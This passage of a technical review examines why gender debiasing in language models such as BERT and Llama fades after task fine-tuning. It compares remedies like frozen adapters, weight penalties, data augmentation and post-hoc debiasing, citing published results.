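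The method changes a word in a prompt and measures how the model's predictions respond. In an example from Vig and colleagues, a model continues "The nurse said that" with "he" 3.1% of the time and "she" 22.4% of the time, a ratio of 0.14. After "The man said that", the figures are 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. The total effect of the change is

effect = [p(he | man) / p(she | man)] / [p(he | nurse) / p(she | nurse)] − 1

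which is about 92.6 here. A fair model would not score zero, because "man" should make "he" more likely. If the ratio for "nurse" were 1, the effect would be about 12.

This formula gives the total effect for the whole model, since nothing in it refers to a head. Liu and colleagues print it, with the prompt "The nurse is great", as the effect of a single head. To isolate a head, Vig and colleagues leave "nurse" in the prompt and give that head the attention weights it would have had with "man". If this raised the ratio from 0.14 to a hypothetical 0.21, the head's indirect effect would be 0.21/0.14 − 1 = 0.5. They also measure a direct effect by changing "nurse" to "man" while keeping the head's original attention weights.

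To study attention heads, both groups used prompts with two people, such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The model can continue with "was caring", which suits the nurse, or "was screaming", which suits the farmer. The intervention replaces "she" with "he".

In GPT-2 Small, Vig and colleagues found that changing 10 of the 144 heads had as much effect on bias as changing all of them. If bias is this concentrated in BERT too, task training could restore a lot of it by altering a few heads. However, their conclusions held less strongly for BERT and similar models than for the GPT-2 family.

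Liu and colleagues mapped the effects of BERT's attention heads after pretraining, after debiasing, and after fine-tuning the debiased model on inference, sentence similarity or biographies. The maps differed at every stage and between the three task models, which had all started from the same debiased model. Some heads had not become less biased during debiasing. The researchers call the changes a "bias-inducing attention shift" and attribute them to forgetting.

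Task training evidently changes which heads contribute to bias, but this doesn't show that the change brings bias back. The one head that the researchers single out, head 9 in layer 4, had a strong effect in the pretrained model and a weaker one in all three task models, so its bias did not return. The maps cover only one random seed, and there are none for an undebiased BERT after the same task training. Its heads might shift just as much. Biased task data could also cause the shift. Penalizing changes to the debiased heads did reduce the return of bias, but it would also make it harder for the model to learn stereotypes from the data.

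### Debiasing that leaves the associations in place

A third explanation is that debiasing mostly hides the pretrained associations. To bring the associations back, task training would then only have to disturb whatever hides them, which might take few updates and no biased data.

Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022), in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, found a clear case of hidden bias. They fine-tuned RoBERTa to predict occupations from biographies, after removing some biographies so that each occupation had equal numbers of men and women. They measured bias as the correlation, across occupations, between the gender gap in correct predictions and the share of women. The correlation was 0.32 for this model and 0.76 for one trained on the full data. They then retrained only the classification layer, which turns the encoder's output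 into an occupation, and left the encoder unchanged. The debiased model's score rose to 0.70 and the other model's to 0.78, so the difference between them shrank from 0.44 to 0.08.

The researchers could have predicted this from the encoder. They trained a probe, a small classifier that tries to predict gender from a model's internal representations, and scored how easily it learned to do so. The score was 3.57 for the debiased model and 4.12 for the ordinary one, not a significant difference. Deleting names and gendered words from the biographies lowered the probe score to 1.70. That method reduced the bias score only to 0.70, but retraining the last layer left the bias score almost unchanged, at 0.71.

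More of CDA's effect survived retraining. On coreference resolution, CDA reduced the difference in F1 between stereotyped and counter-stereotyped sentences from 6.63 to 2.30. After retraining, the difference was 6.07 without CDA and 3.67 with it, so about 55% of the advantage remained. CDA had also made gender significantly harder to extract. These results are relevant to the 2021 work, which also used CDA, although Orgad and colleagues applied it to the task data instead of debiasing the model beforehand.

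Debiasing can even make hidden information easier to find. *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025) describes earlier work in which methods for making models robust to misleading dataset patterns increased the biased information in the models' representations.

### Stereotypes across 780 checkpoints

If debiasing usually leaves the pretrained associations in place, those associations should be hard to remove. The study by Yahia and colleagues provides the most detailed evidence on how long they last. Its roughly 780 checkpoints include three sizes of OLMo 2 from pretraining through post-training (the later stages that turn a model into an assistant), ten copies of a Pythia model with different random seeds, and 25 models that differ in their pretraining data.

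In OLMo 2 1B, the CrowS-Pairs bias score rose from 46% before training to 58% by step 20,000, about 1% of the way through pretraining. The correlation between bias and general language ability across pretraining checkpoints was 0.90. Later training made little difference to the overall score, though some types of bias shifted slightly.

Changing the random seed or pretraining data didn't remove the bias either. Across the ten seeds, the overall CrowS-Pairs score ranged from 48.8% to 52.8%, but the score for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19 points. Across the 25 data recipes, the StereoSet score ranged from 59.4% to 63.7%, so every model was well above the ideal of 50%.

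The researchers then used activation patching to find where the bias sits inside a model and whether post-training moves it. They compared the base and assistant versions of OLMo 2 1B, Qwen2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, with pairs of sentences such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent". The procedure has three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model reads both sentences normally. Its preference is the average log-probability per token of the stereotyped sentence minus that of the other one.
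2. In the corrupted run, the researchers add random noise to the embedding of the group word, "Italy", which weakens the preference.
3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put back one internal state from the clean run.

The recovery score is

recovery = (restored preference − corrupted preference) / (clean preference − corrupted preference)

For gender stereotypes in the base OLMo model, the clean preference was 0.241, and the noise reduced it by 0.096, to 0.145. Restoring the state for the group word at the first layer recovered 0.70 of that drop, bringing the preference back to about 0.212. The noise removed only 40% of the preference, so patching can't explain the other 60%. Some of that 60% may come from the stereotyped word being more common.

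Base and assistant models had similar recovery scores at each layer, differing by at most 0.17. The researchers also inserted internal states from a base model into its assistant version, and vice versa. At the group word in the first layer, the inserted states worked about as well as the model's own, with recovery scores differing by at most 0.024. The strength of the stereotyped preferences changed by −8.9% to +14.1%, depending on the model and the type of bias.

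Yahia and colleagues conclude that effective debiasing has to happen during pretraining, but their results support only the more limited claim that pretrained stereotypes survive ordinary post-training. They did not debias any of the models they studied, and post-training barely changed the weights. The median cosine similarity between weight matrices before and after post-training was 0.987 for Llama, 0.995 for OLMo and 0.9999 for Qwen. With weights this similar, we should expect the internal states to be interchangeable. A method that targeted stereotypes directly might change the models much more.

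Some bias may also appear later in pretraining. Patel, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Dynamics During Training*, asked Pythia-6.9b to identify the gender of people described by their occupations. They measured how far its probabilities were from the correct answer, separately for "male" and "female". The difference between the two was 0.05 at around step 80,000 but 0.73 at the end of pretraining, as the model became more confident about "male" answers. Stopping at step 80,000 would have lowered accuracy on a language benchmark by 1.7%. This test is narrower than those of Yahia and colleagues, but it suggests that not every kind of gender bias levels off early, as bias in sentence preferences did.

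### Does the size of the pretraining data explain it?

Pretrained stereotypes seem to last through later training much better than debiasing does. Ji and colleagues propose a general explanation for such differences, which they call elasticity. They suggest that when something disturbs a model trained on a large dataset and a small one, it will first lose what it learned from the small one.

They measure how well a model fits a dataset by how well it could compress it, since a model that predicts text accurately can encode it in fewer bits. Their theorem concerns a large dataset D₁ (pretraining), a smaller one D₂ (alignment training, which makes a model behave as its developers want) and a much smaller one D₃ (later fine-tuning). As D₃ grows, the model fits both of the others less well, and its fit to D₂ worsens faster by a factor of roughly |D₁| / |D₂|. They compare this to two springs joined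 end to end:

force ∝ size of dataset × loss of fit to that dataset

If the same force acts on two springs, one that is 1,000 times softer stretches 1,000 times as far. Similarly, if the pretraining data are 1,000 times larger than the alignment data, the model's fit to the alignment data should decline about 1,000 times as much as its fit to the pretraining data.

The account agrees with the 2021 experiment in predicting that more task data will do more damage to the debiasing. But the theorem's assumptions fit that experiment poorly:

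- **Relative size.** D₁ should be far larger than D₂. Lauscher and colleagues debiased BERT on a third of its own pretraining sources, so the ratio was only about 3. For the RoBERTa model that Fatemi and colleagues debiased, it was about 26.
- **Independent data.** The datasets should have distinct and independent distributions. CDA text is mostly ordinary pretraining text with a few words swapped.
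- **Order.** The theorem describes a model trained on all three datasets together, but forgetting depends on which one comes last. In a combined dataset, 25,000 inference pairs would be tiny next to 105 million debiasing sentences and should hardly matter. In the actual experiment, they were enough to remove much of the benefit.

Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B first on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews or safe answers, and then on 100 to 2,000 negative reviews or unsafe answers. Models trained on more positive reviews or safe answers performed better at first but deteriorated faster. The researchers call this rebound. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) attributes it to a restoring force that pulls a model back toward its stable pretrained state and is stronger the further the model has moved from that state.

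Simple decay can produce a faster drop, though. In the toy model, each update removes a fixed share of d, so a model with twice the shift loses twice as much per update. But Ji and colleagues also report that the more heavily trained model finishes below the other one, which simple decay would not cause.

These experiments used data that directly oppose the earlier training. The equivalent for a debiased model would be fine-tuning on stereotyped text, which tests the effect of biased data more than that of a neutral task. If rebound does apply to debiasing, stronger debiasing might fade faster, and debiasing might also fade faster in larger models, since Ji and colleagues found that rebound increased with model size from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters.

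So elasticity could plausibly explain why stereotypes outlast debiasing, but it doesn't predict how many task examples a debiased model can be trained on before its bias returns. Researchers could test this explanation by debiasing copies of the same model on different amounts of text, then giving them all the same task training.

### Experiments that would separate the causes

The three explanations make different predictions, at least in their simplest forms:

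| Experiment | Task data teach the bias | Updates overwrite the debiasing | Debiasing only hid the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| More distinct examples, same number of updates | Advantage shrinks | Little difference | Little difference |
| More training on balanced task data | Debiased model stays fair | Debiased model gradually becomes less fair | Debiased model becomes less fair, perhaps very quickly |
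| Training on stereotyped text | Bias returns at a normal speed | Bias returns at a normal speed | Bias returns unusually fast |

For the first experiment, researchers could train one pair of debiased and plain models for one pass over 200,000 MNLI examples, and another pair for 20 passes over 10,000 examples. Each model would get 6,250 updates at a batch size of 32. But a model can memorise 10,000 examples, after which its errors are so small that later updates barely change the weights. Using four passes over 50,000 examples would reduce this problem, and measuring how far the weights moved would show whether the comparison was fair.

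Researchers could balance the task data by adding swapped copies to MNLI, as suggested earlier. If the debiased model still became less fair, they could save checkpoints every few hundred updates to see how quickly fairness declined. A loss of fairness within the first few hundred updates would point towards hidden bias, while a slow decline would point towards overwriting. The two can also occur together, since shallow debiasing is easier to overwrite.

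To interpret relearning speed, researchers need to compare it with that of a model that never learned the stereotypes. A BERT pretrained from scratch on balanced text, like the one from Webster and colleagues, would be a reasonable choice. Researchers would train it and a BERT debiased after ordinary pretraining on the same stereotyped sentences, and count the updates until each reached the bias of an undebiased BERT. If the model pretrained on balanced text took 2,000 updates and the debiased one took 100, the debiased one must have kept most of the old associations. The two models would need similar bias scores at the start, because otherwise one could reach the target sooner just by starting closer to it.

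The probe from Orgad and colleagues would be an easier first check. However, it measures whether a model's representations encode gender, and a model can encode that "she" refers to a woman without associating women with nursing.

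## Ways to keep the debiasing during task training

Lauscher et al. named fairness forgetting and proposed preventing it by freezing the debiased model and training a new module on top of it. Other researchers have tried penalising changes to the debiased weights, debiasing during task training, or debiasing afterwards. Nobody seems to have compared all four approaches on one task, and the evidence for each has different gaps.

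### Training a task adapter on a frozen debiased model

The protected version of ADELE, called ADELE-TA, has a task adapter on top of the debiasing adapter in BERT's layers. Training on MNLI changes only the task adapter and the output layer. BERT's original parameters and the debiasing adapter stay fixed. Lauscher and colleagues compared it with the two fully fine-tuned models:

| Model | What task training changes | Net Neutral | Fraction Neutral | Accuracy |
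|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Everything | 0.082 | 0.010 | 84.77% |
| ADELE | Everything | 0.173 | 0.127 | 84.13% |
| ADELE-TA | Task adapter | 0.504 | 0.557 | 81.30% |

Freezing almost tripled ADELE's NN score and lowered its accuracy by 2.8 points, a loss the researchers consider tolerable. They conclude that freezing retains most of the debiasing.

The paper can't establish this conclusion because neither its main table nor its appendices include an undebiased BERT with a task adapter, so ADELE-TA's fairness advantage over such a model is unknown. If that model had an NN of 0.10, ADELE-TA's advantage would be 0.404 and would be attributable to freezing. If it had an NN of 0.45, the advantage would be only 0.054, less than the 0.091 that remained after full fine-tuning.

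The second case is possible because training an adapter changes the model less. The model may therefore learn less from MNLI, picking up fewer stereotypes and relying less on word overlap. The lower accuracy is consistent with this. Adapters usually lose less accuracy than this, since Houlsby and colleagues came within 0.4% of full fine-tuning on GLUE.

The closest thing to the missing control comes from Xie and Lukasiewicz (2023), in *An Empirical Analysis of Parameter-Efficient Methods for Debiasing Pre-Trained Language Models*. They trained BERT and GPT-2, without debiasing them first, on WinoBias, a coreference dataset with stereotyped and counter-stereotyped sentences. The bias score is the difference in F1 between the two kinds of sentence, and 0 is ideal. These are the results on the harder half of the test:

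| Model and training method | Average F1 | Difference in F1 |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, full fine-tuning | 69.50 | 2.91 |
| BERT, adapter | 66.25 | 0.51 |
| GPT-2, full fine-tuning | 63.40 | −0.14 |
| GPT-2, adapter | 60.33 | 0.74 |

Using an adapter without any debiasing made BERT look fairer and lowered its performance by about three points, a drop similar to ADELE-TA's. The adapter didn't help GPT-2, and each figure comes from a single training run. Lighter training might therefore explain part of ADELE-TA's gain, but we can't tell how much from this experiment.

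Researchers could easily run the control by training plain BERT and ADELE on MNLI, each with full fine-tuning and with a task adapter, and comparing ADELE's advantage over BERT under the two methods. They could also stop the full fine-tuning of ADELE when its accuracy reaches 81.3% and check whether its NN is still far below 0.504.

### Other modular methods

In *PEFTDebias*, Agarwal, Veerubhotla and Bansal (2023) also freeze the debiasing module, but they train the rest of BERT. They first train a small module with CDA while BERT is frozen. Then they insert the module, freeze it and fine-tune BERT on the task.

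The four kinds of module tested each have about 1% as many parameters as BERT. Besides adapters and LoRA, the tests covered prompt tuning, which adds learned vectors to the model's input, and sparse fine-tuning, which changes a few of the model's own weights. The first two score columns below use the same dataset for debiasing and for the task. For Bias-NLI, the module was debiased on biographies and the model was then trained on MNLI.

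| What holds the debiasing | Biographies, gender gap (lower is fairer) | Gab hate speech, false positive difference (lower is fairer) | Bias-NLI, Fraction Neutral (higher is fairer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary BERT) | 13.05 | 1.01 | 0.02 |
| Whole model, not frozen | 12.86 | 1.07 | 0.02 |
| Frozen adapter | 13.22 | 0.78 | 0.02 |
| Frozen prompt vectors | 11.98 | 0.54 | 0.21 |
| Frozen LoRA module | 13.67 | 0.73 | 0.02 |
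| Frozen sparse changes | 12.04 | 0.59 | 0.01 |

All four modules reduced the false positive difference on Gab, but they also lowered F1 by 1.4 to 3.7 points. On a separate set of hate-speech templates, none did better than ordinary BERT, and sparse fine-tuning raised the difference from 0.01 to 0.25. On biographies, two modules narrowed the gap and the other two widened it slightly.

The adapter's result on Bias-NLI is the most relevant to ADELE. The adapter's parameters stayed fixed after debiasing, yet the model did no better than ordinary BERT. An adapter computes its correction from the output of the layers below, so the correction changes when those layers do. The layers above can also learn to cancel it. Keeping an adapter's parameters fixed therefore doesn't guarantee that its effect survives. But this adapter may also have been less effective than ADELE's to begin with, since it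 trained for only 10,000 steps on biographies, while ADELE's trained on 105 million sentences.

Prompt tuning was the only method that helped on all three tasks. Agarwal and colleagues suggest this is because it changes the model's internals so little. The Bias-NLI result is promising, but they don't report how much results varied between runs, and accuracy was half a point lower than ordinary BERT's.

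Freezing can also preserve bad debiasing. When Xie and Lukasiewicz debiased BERT for gender, an adapter lowered its CrowS-Pairs score from 57.25 to 51.68, while full fine-tuning lowered it only to 56.11 (the ideal is 50). For religion, an adapter worsened the score from 62.86 to 68.00. They suspect that the word lists for race and religion are too short and contain too many ambiguous words.

Other modular methods let a user switch debiasing on and off. In *Parameter-efficient Modularised Bias Mitigation via AdapterFusion*, Kumar, Lesota and colleagues (2023) train separate debiasing adapters for attributes such as gender, race and age, then combine them with the task model when needed. They report that on three classification tasks, debiasing was at least as effective as before and task performance was similar. The separate adapters also stopped the model from forgetting one kind of debiasing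 while learning another. Hauzenberger and colleagues (2023) do something similar with removable subnetworks, small sets of weight changes for different kinds of bias.

According to Agarwal and colleagues, developers typically apply both methods during task training and need extra labels for protected attributes. This makes the methods less useful to a team that wants to download a debiased model and reuse it on any task.

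### Penalising changes to the debiased weights

A penalty lets the whole model learn the task but makes it costly to move away from the debiased weights. In the earlier toy model of overwriting, the task loss contained ½cd², which pulled the debiasing shift d towards zero. Adding a penalty of ½λ(d − d₀)² pulls d back towards its starting value, d₀. The two forces balance at

d = d₀ × λ / (λ + c)

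However long training lasts, half of the debiasing remains if λ equals c, and 90% remains if λ is nine times c. But a strong penalty also prevents changes that would help with the task, so it makes sense to apply it only where the debiasing is.

ProSocialTuning, which Liu and colleagues introduced in their 2024 study, applies the penalty to selected attention heads:

1. Measure how much each head contributes to gender bias in the pretrained model, using causal mediation analysis.
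2. Debias the model with CDA and measure every head again. A head counts as successfully debiased if its contribution has fallen.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the debiased model on the task.
4. Add random noise to the copy's parameters and learn how much noise each one can tolerate. Parameters that tolerate little noise are important for the task, and a head's importance is the sum over its parameters.
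5. Go back to the debiased model and fine-tune it on the task with the penalty.

The final training minimises

average task loss + (γ / 144) × Σ wₕ ‖θₕ − θₕ(debiased)‖²

where the sum covers BERT's 144 attention heads, and:

- θₕ is the current set of parameters in head h, and θₕ(debiased) is the set it had after debiasing.
- wₕ is the head's share of the total importance of all successfully debiased heads. It is zero for every other head.
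- γ sets the strength of the penalty. The researchers tried values from 0.001 to 1.

For example, if only two heads were successfully debiased and one was three times as important as the other, their weights would be 0.75 and 0.25. In step 2, the paper's formula selects the heads whose bias fell, although its text mistakenly describes the opposite.

The penalty reduced the return of intrinsic bias on all three tasks, though only slightly on biographies. These are StereoSet scores for BERT, where 50 is ideal:

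| Task | Debiased model | After ordinary fine-tuning | After fine-tuning with the penalty | Share of the increase prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STS-B | 53.20 | 54.53 | 53.55 | 74% |
| Inference | 53.20 | 54.94 | 53.96 | 56% |
| Biographies | 53.20 | 54.78 | 54.67 | 7% |

The extrinsic results look different. Bias on the two classification tasks is the difference between results for men and women, and 0 is ideal:

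| Model | Inference accuracy | Inference bias | Biographies accuracy | Biographies bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 79.5% | 0.021 | 72.2% | 0.018 |
| Debiased, ordinary fine-tuning | 75.1% | 0.020 | 66.8% | 0.013 |
| Debiased, with the penalty | 74.7% | 0.012 | 66.1% | 0.003 |

The penalty had the least effect on StereoSet scores after training on biographies but reduced task bias most there, so the intrinsic and extrinsic results again differed. The researchers attribute the task result to their mediation analysis, which used sentences about gender and occupation that suit biographies better than the other tasks.

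Debiasing causes most of the accuracy loss. On biographies, it lowered accuracy by 5.4 points, and the penalty lowered it by another 0.7 points. With 25 epochs of debiasing instead of 150, accuracy with the penalty rose to 69.7%, but the penalty then reduced bias only from 0.015 to 0.011. The very low bias of 0.003 therefore depends on heavy debiasing.

A penalty could also work just by making the model learn less from the task data. An ablation on STS-B offers some evidence against this. Bias was 0.216 with a penalty on randomly chosen heads and 0.177 with the full method, at almost the same task performance, so it matters which heads the penalty protects. The importance weights seem to matter much less, since bias was 0.180 with a uniform penalty.

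These are averages over three runs, reported without standard deviations, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. The method also requires two mediation analyses and an extra round of fine-tuning. The largest task dataset tested had about 20,000 examples, so we don't know whether the protection would last through training on all of MNLI.

### Debiasing during task training

If the task data contain gender bias, the most direct remedy is to apply CDA to them and keep each example's label. For natural language inference, gendered words must be swapped in both sentences. "A woman bought a car" implies "A woman owns a car", and the same is true with "man" in both sentences. If only the second sentence changes, "entailment" becomes the wrong label.

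Counterfactual data augmentation adds a copy of each task example with its gender words swapped, using a list of word pairs. Both words in a pair then appear equally often with each label. The method worked well for Lu and colleagues on coreference resolution, but it misses names and indirect signs of gender that aren't on the list. It also doubles the size of the dataset and the number of updates per epoch.

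Swapped task data may work best when combined with earlier debiasing. Arzaghi and colleagues found this with a frozen Llama-3.1 model, but the benefit was gone after LoRA fine-tuning.

Another option is to change the training loss. EAR, which Liu and colleagues included in their 2024 comparisons, adds a term based on how widely the model spreads its attention over the words. It needs no debiased model and no gender labels. On the inference task, it produced a bias of 0.013, nearly as low as ProSocialTuning's 0.012, with accuracy almost five points higher. On STS-B, however, it increased bias from 0.197 to 0.233, so whether such a method helps may depend on the task.

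Kamalaruban, Burrell and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Aware Low-Rank Adaptation Under Demographic Privacy Constraints*, designed losses for a developer who isn't allowed to see anyone's gender. A compliance officer holds data with gender labels, the developer holds the task data, and they exchange only LoRA adapters. They tested three methods:

- **Unlearning.** The officer trains an adapter to recognise gender. The developer subtracts it from the model and then trains a task adapter.
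- **Adversarial training.** The two sides take turns. The officer's adapter learns to make gender hard to predict, and the developer's adapter learns the task.
- **Orthogonality loss.** The officer trains an adapter to recognise gender. The developer trains a task adapter with a penalty for overlapping with it. The finished model contains only the task adapter.

They tested these on photos of faces, using an image model with 86 million parameters. The gaps below are differences between men and women in the true positive rate:

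| Method | Baldness, accuracy | Baldness, gap | Age over 40, accuracy | Age over 40, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 98.3% | 0.433 | 89.7% | 0.070 |
| Unlearning | 98.3% | 0.429 | 89.1% | 0.086 |
| Adversarial training | 95.0% | 0.025 | 87.2% | 0.057 |
| Orthogonality loss | 98.6% | 0.017 | 89.9% | 0.076 |

The orthogonality loss nearly eliminated a large gap in detecting baldness and slightly improved accuracy. Adversarial training narrowed the gap almost as much, but only 30% of the people it labelled bald were bald, compared with 58% for ordinary LoRA.

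The baldness result probably depends on very few photos. If about half of the test photos show women, the published rates imply that ordinary LoRA labelled only about five women as bald. The gap's standard deviation between runs was 0.181. The orthogonality loss made little difference on the other tasks, where the gaps were already smaller. As printed, the formula's penalty is smallest when the two adapters are aligned, which is the opposite of what Kamalaruban and colleagues describe, so anyone reusing the method should check the code.

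Unlearning was the only one of the three methods that changed the model before task training and left the training itself unchanged, and it had no clear benefit. That would fit fairness forgetting, but the researchers didn't measure bias between unlearning and task training. None of the methods started from a model debiased in the usual way. The study therefore concerns how to stop a task adapter from learning bias, and doesn't show whether the same losses would protect a debiased language model.

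### Debiasing after task training

Debiasing the model after task training avoids the problem, because there is no later task training to undo it. However, the developer has to repeat the debiasing for every task model, and it may damage what the model learned from the task training.

Liu and colleagues also tested INLP, a method for classifiers, in 2024. They fine-tuned the model on biographies, then repeatedly trained simple classifiers to predict gender from its representations and removed the directions those classifiers used. They then froze the model and retrained its output layer. BERT's accuracy fell only from 72.2% to 71.4%, but its bias rose from 0.018 to 0.038. The method worked much better on RoBERTa. It requires gender labels, so they could use it only on biographies.

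BiasUnlearn, the method from *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning*, is designed for models that generate text. It trains a LoRA module with three losses. One lowers the probability of stereotyped sentences, another raises the probability of their counter-stereotyped versions, and a third keeps predictions on unrelated text close to the original model's. The first is

forgetting loss = −(2/β) × average of log σ(−β × log(p_new / p_old))

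where p_new and p_old are the probabilities that the trained and original models give to a stereotyped sentence, and σ is a function that converts any number to one between 0 and 1. The strength of the push against the sentence is 2σ(β × log(p_new / p_old)). With β = 1, this is 1 at the start, when the two probabilities are equal, and about 0.18 once the sentence is a tenth as probable as before. The push fades as the model forgets, which makes training less likely to wreck the model.

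To avoid overcorrection, the researchers also put some counter-stereotyped sentences in the set to be forgotten. If the StereoSet score for one type of bias falls below 50, they swap the stereotyped and counter-stereotyped sentences for that type and continue.

They then trained the module on a base model and added it to the instruction-tuned version of the same model, with no further training. These are StereoSet scores:

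| Instruction-tuned model | Original | Debiased directly | With the base model's debiasing module |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 65.23 | 49.18 | 53.61 |
| Llama 3 8B | 66.04 | 48.42 | 50.75 |

Measured by distance from 50, the transferred module worked almost as well as direct debiasing on Mistral and slightly better on Llama. Scores on MT-Bench, a conversation test scored out of 10, changed little. Mistral rose from 6.60 to 6.76, and Llama fell from 7.83 to 7.71.

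This suggests that a publisher could release the debiasing module separately, and a developer could fine-tune the ordinary model and add the module at the end. This is more likely to work when fine-tuning has changed the weights only slightly, since the module was made for the original weights. In the three model families that Yahia and colleagues studied, instruction tuning changed the weights very little. Full fine-tuning on a large classification dataset might change them more, and the researchers didn't test the module on a classifier trained this way.

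The transfer scores also come from the benchmark that supplied the training sentences, although the test sentences were different. The module reduced bias on CrowS-Pairs, but the published scores are for base models.

The paper also suggests that once a base model is unbiased, models fine-tuned from it will be essentially unbiased too. The transfer experiment doesn't support this, because it added the debiasing after instruction tuning and no training followed.

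### General remedies for forgetting

General methods for reducing forgetting include mixing in more text and penalising changes in a model's predictions. In 2025, Liu and colleagues tested whether these methods would give debiased models a better balance between fairness and performance. They debiased BERT and the one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 with CDA on 10,000 samples of news text. They then measured bias with StereoSet, general forgetting by how well the models predicted text, and task performance on sentiment analysis.

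Adding news text without gendered words increased BERT's forgetting and worsened its sentiment performance, and both effects grew with the amount of text. BERT still reached a good StereoSet score. Penalising changes in predictions had little effect on forgetting or sentiment performance at any of the three strengths tested, and fairness remained satisfactory.

These results concern the damage that debiasing does to language ability, so they don't show that a penalty fails to protect debiasing during task training. ProSocialTuning penalises changes in selected weights at a later stage and for a different purpose. But a method that preserves the debiased model also preserves any damage the debiasing did, which is probably why ProSocialTuning never recovered the accuracy of ordinary BERT.

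BiasUnlearn had more success with a penalty on predictions. With GPT-2 Large, removing the penalty lowered the language modelling score from 92.95 to 88.22 after 1,000 steps. The penalty may have helped more here because BiasUnlearn deliberately makes some sentences less probable, which can damage the model more than CDA does, so there is more damage to prevent. BiasUnlearn also applies the penalty to text unrelated to stereotypes, where the model's predictions don't need to change.

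Liu and colleagues think combining the answers of a debiased and an undebiased model is more promising. This could recover some of the lost performance, but the developer would have to run two models, and the undebiased one could bring back some of the bias.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

The best remedy depends on why the debiasing fades. Researchers haven't tested most of these combinations, so the table shows what each method should do given how it works:

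| Remedy | If task data teach the bias | If updates overwrite the debiasing | If debiasing only hid the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze the model and train a task adapter | The adapter can still learn the bias | Prevents overwriting | The adapter can still draw on the hidden associations |
| Penalise changes to debiased weights | Slows the learning of bias | Limits overwriting | Helps only while the associations stay hidden |
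| Swap gendered words in the task data | Removes the bias linked to listed words | Leaves the weights unprotected | Gives the model less reason to use the associations |
| Add an adversarial or orthogonality loss | Discourages the model from using gender | Leaves the weights unprotected | Adversarial training may remove some of the hidden information |
| Debias after task training | Can reduce the bias the model has learned | Leaves no later task training to overwrite it | May hide the bias again |

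Freezing the debiased weights does not reliably prevent bias from returning if debiasing only hid it. Orgad and colleagues left a debiased encoder unchanged and retrained just the output layer, and most of the bias came back. A task adapter can change the model's behavior more than an output layer can, so training one could presumably bring the bias back too.

A developer who has a debiased model could reasonably start by freezing it and training a task adapter on data that includes swapped copies. Freezing the model prevents overwriting, the swapped copies address bias in the data, and neither step is difficult. If accuracy drops too much, the developer could try a penalty instead, or fine-tune an ordinary model and debias it afterwards.

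### How to check a model after fine-tuning

Whichever remedy a developer uses, the finished model needs its own test:

1. **Choose a score that matches the decision.** For a hiring filter, this could be the difference between the shares of qualified women and qualified men that it accepts. Swapping the gendered words in test examples and counting how many predictions change is a useful second test, because it works without gender labels.
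2. **Keep an undebiased copy of the starting model.** Give both models the same task data, number of epochs and training method. If the debiased model gets a task adapter, the plain one should get one too.
3. **Test at two or more training sizes.** For a dataset of 100,000 examples, 5,000 and 100,000 would be a good start. Train each model at least five times at each size, since fairness scores can vary a lot between runs.
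4. **Collect enough test examples.** If a model accepts about 80% of qualified people, a test with 200 qualified women and 200 qualified men gives the gap a standard error of 4 percentage points. With 2,000 of each, it is about 1.3 points.
5. **Look at the scores themselves as well as the advantage.** Report accuracy and error rates for each group, because a small gap can also mean that the model does badly for everyone.
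6. **Test again after any further training.** Even a small update to the task data can change the result.

If the debiased model is clearly fairer than the plain model after training on 5,000 examples but not after 100,000, and its own fairness score has got worse, the developer should try protecting the weights or balancing the data. If it is no fairer even at 5,000, the debiasing may never have helped on this task, and freezing the debiased weights would preserve nothing useful. If the advantage disappears only because the plain model has become equally fair, the developer doesn't need a remedy, provided both models are fair enough to use.

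## Whether the effect appears in instruction-tuned models

A developer today usually starts with a chat model instead of a debiased BERT. Some of a chat model's fairness comes from post-training, which typically begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example conversations. Many publishers then use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model to make a preferred answer more probable than a rejected one. The developer adapts the chat model with a small trainable module or just a prompt. Taraghi and colleagues identified nearly 50,000 models on Hugging Face as fine-tuned with small modules, and 96% of them used LoRA.

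For instruction-tuned models, the fairness advantage is the chat model's lead in fairness over its pretrained base model, rather than a debiased model's lead over a plain one. To show fairness forgetting, researchers would have to fine-tune both the chat model and the base model on the same data and show that this lead shrinks. Recent studies mostly compare a chat model before and after fine-tuning, which can show that it became less fair but not that it lost its advantage over the base model.

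### How much fairness post-training adds

Later training can only undo the fairness that post-training added, which may be little. *Bias after Prompting* compares how often a model links male and female pronouns to an occupation. The score is the average size of the difference over 40 occupations, with 0 as the ideal. It was 40.9 points for the base version of Mistral 7B and 34.1 for the instruction-tuned version. For Falcon 40B, it was 30.9 and 29.5. The pattern of bias across occupations also barely changed, with a correlation between the two versions of 0.99 for Mistral and 0.98 for Falcon. Similarly, in the checkpoint study by Yahia and colleagues, post-training left most stereotyped preferences in place.

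Other kinds of post-training have mixed effects. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained three base models on survey answers typical of different groups, such as Democrats and Republicans. They varied each group's share of the answers from 0% to 100%. Training used SFT alone or followed it with DPO, GRPO (a reinforcement learning method that compares several sampled answers), or both. They weren't trying to debias the models, but they measured social bias before and after:

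| Model | BBQ bias, ambiguous | BBQ bias, disambiguated | DiscrimEval | CrowS-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.109 → 0.153 | 0.045 → 0.060 | 0.023 → 0.023 | 67.5% → 63.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.246 → 0.181 | 0.067 → 0.070 | 0.071 → 0.052 | 52.7% → 50.8% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.178 → 0.179 | 0.090 → 0.109 | 0.033 → 0.037 | 68.6% → 65.9% |

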